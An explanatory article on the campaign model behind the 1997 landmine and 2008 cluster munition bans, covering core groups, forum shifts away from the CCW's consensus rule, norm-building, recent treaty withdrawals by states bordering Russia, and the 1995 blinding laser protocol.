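# How the campaign model behind the landmine ban spread to AI

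## What the campaign model consists of

In the 1990s and 2000s, coalitions of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) worked with a few middle-sized states to ban two kinds of weapon that many armies then held. They won a treaty against antipersonnel landmines in 1997 and another against cluster munitions in 2008. Antipersonnel landmines are small charges that go off when a person steps on or near them. A cluster munition is a bomb or shell that scatters dozens or hundreds of smaller ones, and those that fail to explode lie in the fields much as mines do. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties.

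The campaign model is the set of tactics these coalitions used. Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, adopted much of it. Parts of it have also reappeared in campaigns about facial recognition, the conduct of technology companies and the most capable AI models. Some of these campaigns inherited the tactics, and others may have used similar ones by coincidence.

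The people who ran the weapons campaigns call their approach humanitarian disarmament, which means restricting weapons because of the harm they do to people, with civil society taking a leading part. In *The Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots*, Human Rights Watch traces the concept to 1997, when the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the Nobel Peace Prize.

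Campaigners for a landmine ban argue that a state has reason to give up its own mines even if others refuse, because a mine that a farmer treads on ten years after a war maims him whatever the neighbouring army keeps in its depots. Arms control between rival powers, by contrast, works only if both sign. The United States and the Soviet Union each accepted a cap on missile launchers in 1972 because the other did, to keep a balance that neither would be tempted to upset. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the ICBL, put civilians ahead of "a narrowly conceived national security interest" at a Harvard conference that Docherty, Levine-Spound and Osman (2018) summarised in *Humanitarian Disarmament*. The humanitarian treaties follow the same priority. Besides banning use, production, stockpiling and transfer, they oblige members to destroy their stocks, clear contaminated land and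 help survivors.

This reasoning is weaker for a state that expects an invasion, because such a state does care what weapons its neighbour keeps. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 and 2026 on national security grounds (Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament*, 2026).

### The steps of a campaign

A weapon can do harm for decades without becoming an international issue. It often becomes one when it is taken up by a gatekeeper, an established organisation whose adoption of an issue brings others to it. The two main gatekeepers on weapons are Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020), which compares the campaigns on landmines, blinding lasers and autonomous weapons, cites research on the effects of the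 two organisations' choices. Negotiations followed when they took up small arms, but there were none on depleted uranium, which they passed over. This suggests that their support matters, though organisations with limited staff presumably also pick issues that look winnable, which would produce the same correlation. On landmines, smaller groups with field experience, among them Physicians for Human Rights, were the first to push for action. Human Rights Watch then helped to launch the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in 1992.

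The next step is to build a coalition around one demand. The ICBL grew to more than a thousand organisations that otherwise had little in common. Its members at a 2001 Geneva conference included the American Bar Association, the Lutheran World Federation and the Mennonite Central Committee. They could all ask for a total ban without negotiating the details among themselves. Human Rights Watch also argues that a ban is clearer than regulation, is easier to enforce, leaves governments no lawful stock to misuse, and creates more stigma, so that using the weapon disgraces even those who never accepted the ban. The drawback is that a ban makes no exception for a government with one limited use in mind, and the United States stayed outside the landmine treaty after its negotiators tried to weaken it.

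The model also relies on evidence. Before the campaign, most military officers regarded the mine as a routine defensive weapon that was cheap, effective and legal. Campaigners challenged this view with field hospital records showing how many people mines were injuring and in how many countries, along with photographs and testimony from people who had lost legs. They also counted the costs of clearance, unusable farmland and lifelong care. Goose recalled that governments came to rely on the NGOs for facts: "We knew more than they did." However, Rosert and Sauer note that the campaign presented civilians as the most likely victims of mines despite data to the contrary.

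If the evidence takes hold, the burden of proof moves from campaigners, who had to show that the weapon is intolerable, to armies, which now have to show that they need it. To help shift the burden, the ICBL used studies arguing that mines had little effect on the outcome of wars, and it published lists of the governments for and against a ban during the negotiations. The best sign that the burden has moved is that users start making excuses. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, point to American officials' explanations of why they had to keep mines in South Korea. They argue that the officials would have had nothing to explain if there had been no emerging rule against mines.

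NGOs cannot adopt a treaty, so the model needs a small group of governments, called the core group, to sponsor the talks and work with the coalition. Canada led on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions. These governments host conferences, circulate drafts and lobby their allies, which NGOs can do only as outsiders. In the landmine talks, only states that had declared support for a ban had full voting rights. Other states attended as observers, as did the NGOs. When an existing forum blocks the ban, the core group moves the talks elsewhere.

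Once a treaty exists, the coalition monitors compliance with it. The ICBL set up its Landmine Monitor in 1998, a year before the Mine Ban Treaty came into force. The treaty has no inspectorate, so the monitor's published reports do part of the work of checking compliance, and they give campaigners specific conduct to stigmatize. By the monitor's count in 2025, 94 member states had destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

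Nobody has established which of these steps make a campaign succeed. Rosert and Sauer say their comparison cannot rank the components or show which combination is enough. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, examined the circumstances and concluded that security campaigns need high uncertainty about policy, an issue that campaigners can reframe, significant resources and strategic partners. On that view, a campaign could follow every step and still fail if governments had already made up their minds.

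### The consensus rule and the change of forum

Both bans came out of frustration with the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty, now with 128 parties, that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its parties take decisions by consensus. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), a paper from the UN's disarmament office, describes consensus as the absence of formal objection. This is less demanding than unanimity, because a government can put its reservations about a text on record and still let it pass. But a single government's objection can stop a decision however many others favour it, so every party has a veto in practice. Governments that agree with the objector can also keep quiet and let it take the blame.

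States can veto procedural decisions as well as substantive ones. In November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the CCW's annual meeting unless the other parties restricted the participation of observers. So the parties held the three-day meeting informally, as Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*.

The treaty itself does not require consensus. Disarmament Insight (2011), a blog on disarmament diplomacy, pointed out that Article 8, which governs amendments and review conferences, does not contain the word "consensus". The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) likewise refer only to Article 8. Consensus is a habit that the parties have been careful to record. According to the Second CCW Review Conference's *Final Document* (2001), the president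 stated at the opening that parties had always proceeded by consensus and had taken no decisions by vote. Rosert and Sauer therefore suggest that campaigners press the CCW to start voting, but the states that benefit from the veto would presumably object and could walk out if outvoted.

The landmine and cluster munition campaigns took the other option, a forum shift, and moved negotiations from the blocked body into one where willing states could proceed and vote. The CCW's first review conference, in 1995–96, tightened the rules on mines but did not ban them. Canada then invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa, and the final negotiation opened in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide matters when consensus failed. The parties to the cluster munition treaty also decide matters of substance by two-thirds, according to the rules of procedure published by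 UNODA, the UN disarmament office. In such a forum, an objector can vote against a ban or stay away, but it cannot by itself stop the other states from adopting one.

Campaigners do not always have to leave the UN. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a consensus conference in March 2013, its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote and adopted it by 154 to 3 on 2 April. The CCW sometimes works too, and its parties agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995. But campaigners on autonomous weapons have concluded, as earlier campaigners did, that they need another forum. In 2023 Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* included a call to move the subject to "a more democratic forum".

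Shifting negotiations to another forum cannot bind the states that object. China, India and Russia did not take part in the landmine talks. Campaigners are counting on stigma to influence armies that the treaty does not bind, and Ebo and Prizeman think the chance of success depends on the subject. They write that flexible voting could plausibly win broad support for humanitarian rules, whereas a measure on possessing nuclear weapons needs the consent of the states that have them.

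### Norm entrepreneurs, framing and grafting

Much of the vocabulary political scientists use to describe what such campaigns do goes back to Finnemore and Sikkink. They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. People recognise a norm by the disapproval that follows when someone breaks it.

A norm entrepreneur is a person or organisation that pushes for a norm before most others accept it. Henri Dunant, a Swiss businessman, saw the wounded left on the battlefield of Solferino in 1859 and spent the following years persuading governments that armies should spare and treat them. His effort led to the Red Cross and the first Geneva Convention.

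Framing means describing an issue so that certain features stand out. A landmine is a cheap way to guard a border, but it can also maim a child fetching water, and the campaign got ministers to think of the child. Rosert and Sauer add that a frame has to suit the object as well as the audience, a condition earlier writers had neglected. "Mines maim civilians" is short, concrete and easy to illustrate, and few technologies can be summed up in a sentence like that.

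Grafting means attaching a new rule to one that people already accept. Opponents of cluster munitions called them "de facto landmines" because unexploded bomblets can later injure or kill anyone who touches them. A government that had signed the 1997 landmine treaty then had to explain why it tolerated the same injuries from a different weapon.

Finnemore and Sikkink also argue that a norm reaches a tipping point once a critical mass of states accepts it, and agreement then spreads quickly among the rest. Rosert and Sauer put the critical mass at roughly a third of all states, including influential ones. This threshold is a theoretical rule of thumb, but it explains why campaigners count supporting governments so anxiously.

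### Grading inheritance and results

British opponents of the slave trade used coalitions, survivors' testimony and shocking pictures in the 1780s, long before the landmine campaign. A later campaign that uses them may have learned them from the ICBL or from no particular source, so similarity alone is poor evidence that the ICBL was its model.

A transplanted campaign is one that demonstrably took over people, organisations or tactics from the landmine and cluster munition campaigns. The strongest evidence is that the same people or organisations are involved. Rosert and Sauer report that campaigners with years of experience on landmines and cluster munitions build strategy for the campaign against autonomous weapons, which is enough for that campaign to qualify. The next best evidence is what campaigners themselves say. Beatrice Fihn, then director of the International Campaign to Abolish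 Nuclear Weapons, said at the Harvard conference in 2018 that it had modelled its efforts largely on the ICBL's. Such statements are slightly less reliable because a young campaign benefits from associating itself with a famous one. Shared tactics without any known link between the people are weaker evidence still, and they count only if the tactic is unusual, such as a core group taking a treaty out of a consensus forum. A petition is too common to count. A campaign that shows only a general resemblance does not qualify.

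The model also needs a scale for what a campaign wins, since "restriction" can mean anything from a company's promise to a treaty. The weapons campaigns include an example of each level.

| Result | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No new limit | The attempt to tighten the CCW's rules on incendiary weapons at its 2021 review conference |
| Voluntary pledge | A promise without legal force | The 2022 political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas |
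| Local or partial law | Binding, but only in one place or for one use | Belgium's national ban on antipersonnel mines |
| Law with wide exceptions | Binding and general, but much of the practice stays legal | The CCW's amended mines protocol of 1996, which still allows detectable mines that destroy themselves |
| Binding ban | Binding on all who accept it, with few or no exceptions | The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty |

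The order is rough, because a city's outright ban may constrain its police more than a national law full of exemptions constrains anyone. A few objecting countries again caused the failure in the top row, according to Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021).

Adopting a rule and changing behaviour are separate outcomes, so a count of treaty signatures is a poor measure of a campaign's success. Finnemore and Sikkink separate the two because anyone asking whether a norm affects conduct cannot use that conduct as proof that the norm exists. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, yet Adam Bower's *Entrapping Gulliver*, a study of 25 years of American policy, traces how successive administrations made concessions to the campaigners' arguments and began looking for alternatives to the mine. Ukraine did join, but in July 2025 it suspended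 the treaty in the middle of a war, a step that Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic calls unlawful.

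## Landmines and cluster munitions

### The landmine ban

Several of the organisations that founded the ICBL in October 1992 had spent years treating people injured by mines. Handicap International began by fitting artificial limbs for Cambodian refugees in Thailand, and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation ran a clinic for amputees in Phnom Penh. These organisations knew mines through the injuries they caused, while defence ministries saw them as ordinary equipment and controlled most of the technical information about them.

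The campaigners responded with their own research. In *From Landmines to Algorithms*, a policy paper on what arms control can learn from the landmine talks, Kamnerdrat (2026) describes how Physicians for Human Rights and Human Rights Watch used field data from Cambodia to argue that most mine victims were civilians. That allowed them to present mines as a public health crisis. Human Rights Watch and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation produced the studies that questioned the military value of mines.

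Handicap International had its greatest influence in France, where it stirred up public anger about mine injuries. In 1993 the French government asked the UN to convene a review conference of the CCW, and campaigners hoped it would ban the weapon. The conference opened in Vienna in September 1995, broke up without agreement, and closed in Geneva on 3 May 1996 with the amended protocol, which still allowed some mines. In *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, Maslen and Herby (1998), both members of the ICRC's delegation to the later treaty talks, recall widespread dismay at the result.

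Two diplomats had prepared for this failure. In April, Werner Ehrlich of Austria informally drafted a treaty with a total ban, according to the encyclopedia article *Ottawa Treaty*. As the conference closed, Canada's ambassador announced that his government would invite the states that wanted a ban to a strategy meeting later that year (Maresca 2009).

Fifty states took part in that meeting in Ottawa in October 1996, and another 24 sent observers. The participants adopted a declaration committing them to work for a ban treaty at the earliest possible date. Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, then invited all governments to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign a finished treaty, although they had not yet negotiated any of it. The president of the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General supported him, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Anti-Personnel Mines around the World*.

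Axworthy's invitation reduced what a reluctant government could achieve by stalling. Talks in the CCW went on until the most reluctant party was content, so an objector lost nothing by delaying. Axworthy had set the date and purpose in advance, so a government that disliked them could only choose whether to come.

The United States, Britain and France at first preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing UN-linked body in Geneva that also works by consensus. Ten governments, including Canada, Austria, Norway, Mexico, the Philippines and South Africa, formed the core group promoting the Ottawa process instead. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Adoption of the Convention* records that on 10 December 1996 the UN General Assembly voted by 155 to none, with 10 abstentions, to pursue a ban vigorously. The vote overstated the support, because the resolution did not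 say where the talks would be held and did not commit anyone to sign. A year later, 122 governments signed the convention.

The core group kept to the deadline by meeting every couple of months. Representatives of 111 countries discussed the Austrian draft in Vienna in February 1997, and a meeting in Bonn in April dealt with verification. In June, 154 countries sent delegations to Brussels, where 97 governments signed a declaration calling for final negotiations in Oslo based on the Austrian draft. These figures come from an ICRC account reproduced by lagen.nu. Kamnerdrat writes that NGOs circulated legal drafts and criticised government proposals at the early meetings, and that the ICBL and the ICRC acted as technical consultants to the Canadian, Austrian and Norwegian delegations. Meanwhile, Handicap International kept up the pressure in France, which dropped its support for the Conference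 on Disarmament and joined the Ottawa process.

A state had to endorse the Brussels Declaration to take part fully in the Oslo conference, which ran from 1 to 18 September. This rule kept out governments that wanted to argue about whether to have a ban. The United States endorsed the declaration shortly before the conference and came as a full participant for the first time. It wanted the treaty to include exceptions for South Korea and for the antipersonnel mines that it packed together with anti-tank mines, a nine-year delay, stronger verification, and an easier way for a state under attack to withdraw.

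The voting rule made these changes very hard to win. The Austrian draft was the basic text, so changing it required a two-thirds majority if delegates could not agree. Eighty-nine states adopted the treaty at the end of the conference. If all of them had voted on an amendment, it would have needed 60 votes, and 30 states could have blocked it. African countries made up about a third of the participants. The Acronym Institute, which reported on the talks, described how these countries, including heavily mined Angola and Mozambique, held together against concessions to the United States. The two-thirds rule removed the single objector's veto and also let a large minority block attempts to weaken the ban.

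The United States withdrew its proposals and did not sign. On 3 and 4 December 1997, fourteen months after Axworthy's invitation, 122 governments signed the treaty in Ottawa. It came into force on 1 March 1999. Its first article forbids members to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines "under any circumstances", and the treaty allows no reservations. Members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land of mines.

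The procedure was less new than its admirers thought. Rutherford (1999), in *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions*, compares it with the Hague peace conference of 1899, which banned expanding bullets and asphyxiating gases by majority vote without the support of many major powers. The Ottawa process added campaigning organisations, which helped write the treaty and then monitored compliance.

### The cluster munition ban

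Human Rights Watch and other ICBL members founded the Cluster Munition Coalition in 2003, and the two campaigns later merged into one organisation with a joint research project. Because the same people ran both campaigns, the cluster munition campaign is the clearest case of the landmine model spreading to another weapon.

They again began in the CCW. In 2003 its parties agreed a protocol on explosive remnants of war, which covers clearing unexploded munitions after the fighting but does not restrict the use of cluster munitions. In the last days of its war with Hezbollah in August 2006, Israel fired large numbers of cluster munitions into southern Lebanon. The UN estimated that they left up to a million unexploded bomblets in villages, orchards and fields. At the CCW's third review conference that November, a group of governments proposed negotiations on cluster munitions, but the conference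 agreed only to further discussion among experts. On its last day, Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, invited governments that wanted a ban to Oslo.

Norway copied the Canadian method closely. Forty-nine governments came to Oslo in February 2007, and 46 of them promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. Japan, Poland and Romania declined. Further conferences followed in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, and only states that subscribed to the Wellington declaration could take part fully in the final negotiation in Dublin in May 2008. The rules again allowed a two-thirds vote, but the delegates adopted the text without using it.

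The campaign against cluster munitions had a harder problem of definition. A mine set off by a person's footstep is easy to describe, and the landmine campaign could call for a ban on all of them. In Oslo the governments had promised to ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", but several armies maintained that their modern types caused no such harm. They cited bomblets with a self-destruct mechanism, which the makers said left about one dud in a hundred.

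The argument that cluster munitions were "de facto landmines" depended on these failure rates. If almost every bomblet exploded on impact, few would be left for a farmer to tread on, and the comparison with mines would fail. So campaigners and Norwegian military researchers went to Lebanon to examine the M85, an Israeli bomblet with a self-destruct mechanism, and found that about one in ten had failed to explode. Reliability had been the main justification for exempting supposedly safer types, and the finding made it difficult to defend. Britain, which had its own M85s and wanted to keep them, gave way during the Dublin conference.

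The treaty that 107 states adopted on 30 May 2008 bans all use, production, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions, with some exceptions. It does not cover weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic devices that destroy or deactivate it. It also allows members to fight alongside allies who have not joined, which NATO governments wanted because the United States was not joining. Ninety-four states signed the treaty in Oslo in December 2008, and it came into force on 1 August 2010.

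The CCW returned to cluster munitions in 2011, when the United States, supported by Russia, China and other large producers, sought a protocol that would have banned only the older types. About fifty governments, most of them members of the 2008 convention, refused to agree because a weaker rule would have given legal cover to the weapons they had just banned. Their refusal stopped the protocol because the CCW decides by consensus, a rule they had earlier left the CCW talks to escape.

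### Effects on states that did not join

Campaigners claim that the treaties changed the behaviour of governments that never accepted them. The annual monitoring reports for 2026 provide a partial check on this claim. The Associated Press report *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (Rising, 2026) gives the figures for mines, and Mines Action Canada (2026), a member of both campaigns, gives those for cluster munitions.

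| | Antipersonnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| States bound by the ban | 162 | 112, with 12 more signatories |
| Stocks that members have destroyed | More than 55 million mines | 1.49 million munitions holding 179 million submunitions |
| Governments that used them, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Ukraine | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand, Ukraine |
| People killed or injured in 2025 | 6,929, including victims of other explosive remnants | 1,063 |

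The treaties' effect on members shows most clearly in the stockpiles. When the mine treaty opened for signature, more than a hundred governments held an estimated 100 to 200 million antipersonnel mines, according to *The Ottawa Process and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty* (2009). If that estimate was right, members have since destroyed between a quarter and a little over half of the world's stock. Most of the remainder presumably belongs to states outside the treaty, led by Russia and China.

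Mine use by states outside the treaty is harder to interpret. The newsletter Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) observes that even the major holdouts largely avoided mines for many years. The United States, for instance, laid almost none in Afghanistan and Iraq after 2001. Stigma may explain some of this restraint, but an army that patrols another country and drives its roads every day has little use for minefields, so the United States would probably have laid few even without the stigma. The war in Ukraine is a better test because mines are useful to both sides, and Russia has laid them extensively there.

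In the first fifteen years of the cluster munitions convention, only ten countries used the weapons, none of them a member, according to UN News' *Ukraine records highest toll from cluster munitions for third year running* (2025). Researchers have not confirmed any use by a member since the convention's adoption in 2008. Eighteen countries have stopped making cluster munitions, but all of them except Argentina went on to join the convention, so the figure mainly reflects what members did. Campaigners also pressed banks and pension funds to stop investing in manufacturers, but 18 states outside the convention still make cluster munitions or reserve the right to do so. Researchers found evidence of recent production in nine of them, including Poland and Romania, which had refused the Oslo promise in 2007.

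Governments outside the convention sometimes speak as if cluster munitions were disgraceful. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), the research arm of the two campaigns, noted that Israel and Cambodia, both non-members, had protested against the alleged use of the weapon on their territory. These protests are some evidence of stigma, because a government would gain little by accusing an enemy of using a weapon that nobody minded, but they are weak evidence that the accuser feels bound to avoid it. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States, five years after announcing that its last manufacturer had stopped. There are also allegations that Israel has used them in Lebanon and the Palestinian territories since 2023, and that Israel or the United States used them in Iran in 2026. The monitor's researchers told The National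 (2026) that they could not verify these allegations.

The United States also relaxed its policy on transfers in wartime. It began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and decided in November 2024 to send antipersonnel mines as well. It announced the decision on mines days before the mine treaty's members opened a review conference in Cambodia, where survivors joined a protest against the decision. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that the United States and Türkiye both disclosed plans in 2026 to transfer more cluster munitions to Ukraine. In August the State Department notified Congress of one planned delivery, which Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026) puts at almost 50,000 weapons.

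The casualty figures are a poor measure of the treaties' success because they depend on particular wars. The count for mines and explosive remnants was the highest since 2020. Half of the victims were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the mine treaty. In Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents lay mines, 1,891 people were killed or injured. In Syria the number rose by more than half, to 1,602, after the fall of the Assad government let people return to land still full of munitions. Armed groups in a dozen other countries also laid mines, and a treaty between governments affects them only indirectly.

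The cluster munition figures fit the campaign's main argument less well. Attacks caused 946 of the 1,063 casualties in 2025, and unexploded remnants caused 117. Ukraine alone accounted for 927. The "de facto landmines" comparison applies only to the remnants, which caused about a ninth of the recorded casualties in a year of heavy fighting. In Laos, where the bombing stopped more than fifty years ago, remnants cause all the harm. Campaigners object to the attacks on separate grounds, arguing that a weapon that scatters bomblets over a wide area cannot be aimed only at soldiers when civilians are among them.

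Clearance has been a more lasting benefit. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024, according to Global Rift's account of the monitoring data. Croatia declared in March 2026 that it had cleared its last known minefield.

### The withdrawals

Lithuania was the first country to leave the cluster munition convention. It gave notice in September 2024, and its withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. Its government argued that a country preparing to defend itself should not give up a weapon that Russia was using freely. Twelve days later, the defence ministers of Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine treaty as well. Finland decided to leave it too that spring. All five gave notice during the summer, and the last withdrawal, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026.

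The five governments gave nearly identical reasons: Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had transformed their security, and they could not rule out any means of defending their borders while their likely attacker had no such restriction. The defence ministers also promised to keep respecting the laws of war, including the protection of civilians. Lithuania was the only one of the five that had joined the cluster munition convention.

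A provision in the mine treaty helps explain why these governments withdrew before any war had reached them. A member can withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over. The drafters wanted to prevent armies from dropping the ban when they were most tempted to use mines. But the clause also gives a government that fears invasion a reason to leave early, because it could not leave during the invasion.

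Ukraine had joined the treaty in 2005 and was at war, so a withdrawal could not take effect until the war ended. In July 2025 it announced instead that it was suspending the treaty's operation. Its foreign ministry said that Russia had used antipersonnel mines since 2014 and that their mass use since 2022 had given the aggressor "an asymmetric advantage". Canada, the UN and the monitor's legal researchers replied that the treaty contains no right to suspend it. Their reading is hard to fault, since the ban applies "under any circumstances" and a member that withdraws during a war remains bound until the war is over. Landmine Monitor researchers have since reported that Ukraine is using mines, which makes it the only member state on their 2026 list of government users.

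Both treaties have lost few members. The mine treaty had 166 on 1 December 2025 and 162 in November 2026, after five countries left and Lebanon joined. The cluster munition convention fell from 112 members to 111 when Lithuania left, then returned to 112 when Vanuatu's membership took effect on 1 March 2026, though new members now join slowly. These totals are a poor measure of how much pressure the stigma against the weapons can withstand. Vanuatu was unlikely ever to use cluster munitions and gave up almost nothing by joining, whereas Finland, which left the mine treaty, has a land border with Russia of more than 1,300 kilometres.

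The states for which the ban was a serious sacrifice are more informative. Six NATO members share a land border with Russia, and five of them have left the mine treaty. The sixth, Norway, has chosen to stay. It was in the core group for the mine treaty and led the process on cluster munitions. Lebanon joined even though Israel had fought a war on its territory in 2024. So the threat of invasion does not by itself determine whether a state joins or stays. A government's history with the treaty seems to matter too. Finland and Poland joined only in 2012, long after most of Europe, while Norwegian ministers had spent two decades presenting these bans as a national achievement.

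The way governments left the treaty is also mixed evidence. All of them gave formal notice, explained themselves and waited out the six months, and Ukraine looked for a legal argument instead of quietly ignoring the treaty. Finnemore and Sikkink proposed that excuses are a sign that a rule exists, and by that test the stigma against mines has survived. But excuses do not protect civilians from mines. These governments judged that they could bear the disgrace, and they faced few consequences because most of their allies did not want to quarrel with countries that might soon have to fight Russia.

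The campaigns tried to deter withdrawals by criticizing them publicly. When the five states withdrew, the other major disarmament campaigns joined the ICBL in condemning the decisions. Human Rights Watch (2025) urged governments to be "loud and clear" in doing the same, and the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) quoted the ICBL's warning that "turning back is not an option" given the human cost. On cluster munitions, Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026) said that Lithuania's departure had further eroded the norm. Diplomats described the departure more mildly. A draft review of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026), prepared for its conference in Laos that September, recorded that Lithuania had left while "exercising its national sovereignty". In Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions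 Use* (2026), a Cambodian official said afterwards that the conference had strongly condemned any use of the weapon by anyone.

Campaigners have had more difficulty answering the military argument than the legal one. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic advises campaigners to tell governments that a ban keeps a harmful weapon out of an enemy's arsenal. That argument works between two members of the treaty but does not help Estonia, whose likely enemy, Russia, never joined and is laying mines next door. The older argument that mines hardly affect the outcome of wars has also become less persuasive since Russian minefields helped to stop Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, which is relevant to the wider suspicion that only weapons of little military use get banned.

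The campaigners' best remaining argument is their original one, that a mine laid to stop an invader stays in the ground after the invader has gone and injures the defender's own people. The governments on Russia's border accept this but have concluded that occupation would be worse.

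## Blinding lasers and nuclear weapons

Many of the governments that accepted the bans on landmines and cluster munitions had stocks to destroy. Campaigners against autonomous weapons also cite two bans that worked differently. Governments adopted the first, the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, as a preventive ban, before the weapon was in wide use and with the consent of the countries developing it. None of the nine states that have nuclear weapons has joined the second, the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

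### The blinding laser protocol

Armies use lasers to measure distances and to guide bombs to their targets. A strong enough beam also burns the retina, and surgeons cannot repair the damage. Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding people with lasers in 1973 (Arkin, 1995, *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*). In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the practice illegal. The ICRC lawyer Doswald-Beck (1996) recalled in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that a few states with an interest in the weapons objected, and that most others thought the weapons were science fiction.

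The ICRC then held four meetings of experts. In June 1989 laser specialists, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers considered whether anyone was likely to manufacture the weapons on a large scale. The second meeting, in 1990, covered the technical and medical effects. Opponents of a ban argued that a soldier was better off blinded than killed, so participants at the third meeting, that November, used statistics of battle injuries to compare blindness with other wounds. The fourth meeting, in April 1991, brought together 37 officials from 22 countries, attending in a personal capacity, to discuss the law. They disagreed about whether existing rules prohibited blinding by laser, but the vast majority wanted a specific rule and suggested adding a protocol to the CCW.

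The ICRC needed this evidence because the usual humanitarian argument did not apply to a weapon that can be aimed precisely at soldiers and does not kill them. Officials who agreed that civilians deserve protection found it hard to accept limits on how badly an army may injure enemy troops. So the ICRC appealed to the fear of blindness, which people already had even though the weapon was unfamiliar. In September 1994 it published an eight-page brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

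Governments had called the CCW's first review conference to deal with landmines, and Sweden had to press persistently to leave room for a new protocol on any other subject. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a protocol on lasers, and only the United States opposed it. The US delegate, Michael Matheson, said that the difficulties it would create for legitimate military lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit. Under the consensus rule, this objection was enough to stop the protocol.

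The American position changed within eight months. That spring the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser at an arms fair, with a leaflet that said it could injure the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser, the Laser Countermeasure System, that could blind a person permanently from up to a kilometre away. Human Rights Watch used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain an army legal review of the system, and in May it published a report on ten American blinding-laser programmes. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress urged the defense secretary, William Perry, to forbid deliberate blinding. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference, the Pentagon announced that it would forbid the practice and support a ban. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and had "no ascertainable military requirements".

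The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995. It forbids members to use or transfer laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of their functions. The ICRC had pressed for that wording because France understood "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon with a second use.

The rest of the protocol is narrow. The ICRC had wanted to ban blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the device, and Sweden had proposed banning any use of lasers against people that was meant or expected to seriously damage their eyesight. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a range-finder would face war crimes charges. Germany replied that delegates should worry about the victims instead. A few interested states settled the wording among themselves and presented it as the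 only possible version. The protocol permits lasers that dazzle temporarily, and it excuses accidental blinding if armies take feasible precautions. It does not ban production, because four states argued that such a ban would require inspections.

Another exemption covers lasers aimed at optical equipment. Campaigners objected that aiming a laser at a pair of binoculars blinds the person holding them without damaging the binoculars. Doswald-Beck argues that such blinding would be deliberate and therefore still illegal, but the text does not settle the matter.

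### Why the consensus rule did not stop the laser ban

The campaigners had one main opponent, the US government, which a critical report and letters from Congress could influence, so they did not need a mass movement. Rosert and Sauer describe the campaign as less concerted than the one against landmines and note that the ICRC offered governments expertise instead of shaming them. The landmine campaign also helped indirectly, because the European Parliament, the Organization of African Unity and the Inter-Parliamentary Union endorsed the laser protocol in resolutions mainly about mines.

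The narrow text meant that armies gave up little, and Matheson said at a 2022 UNODA webinar that the limited scope had helped to convince reluctant states. But the United States changed its mind before the negotiations began, so the narrow text does not explain its decision. A better explanation is that American officers could expect to become victims themselves. The ICRC warned that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and participants at its 1991 meeting heard that rich countries would have the weapon to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to CCW delegates, says this reasoning helped to convince militaries that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon. This is the usual reasoning behind arms control, and it suits a consensus forum much better than the landmine campaigners' case for unilateral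 disarmament.

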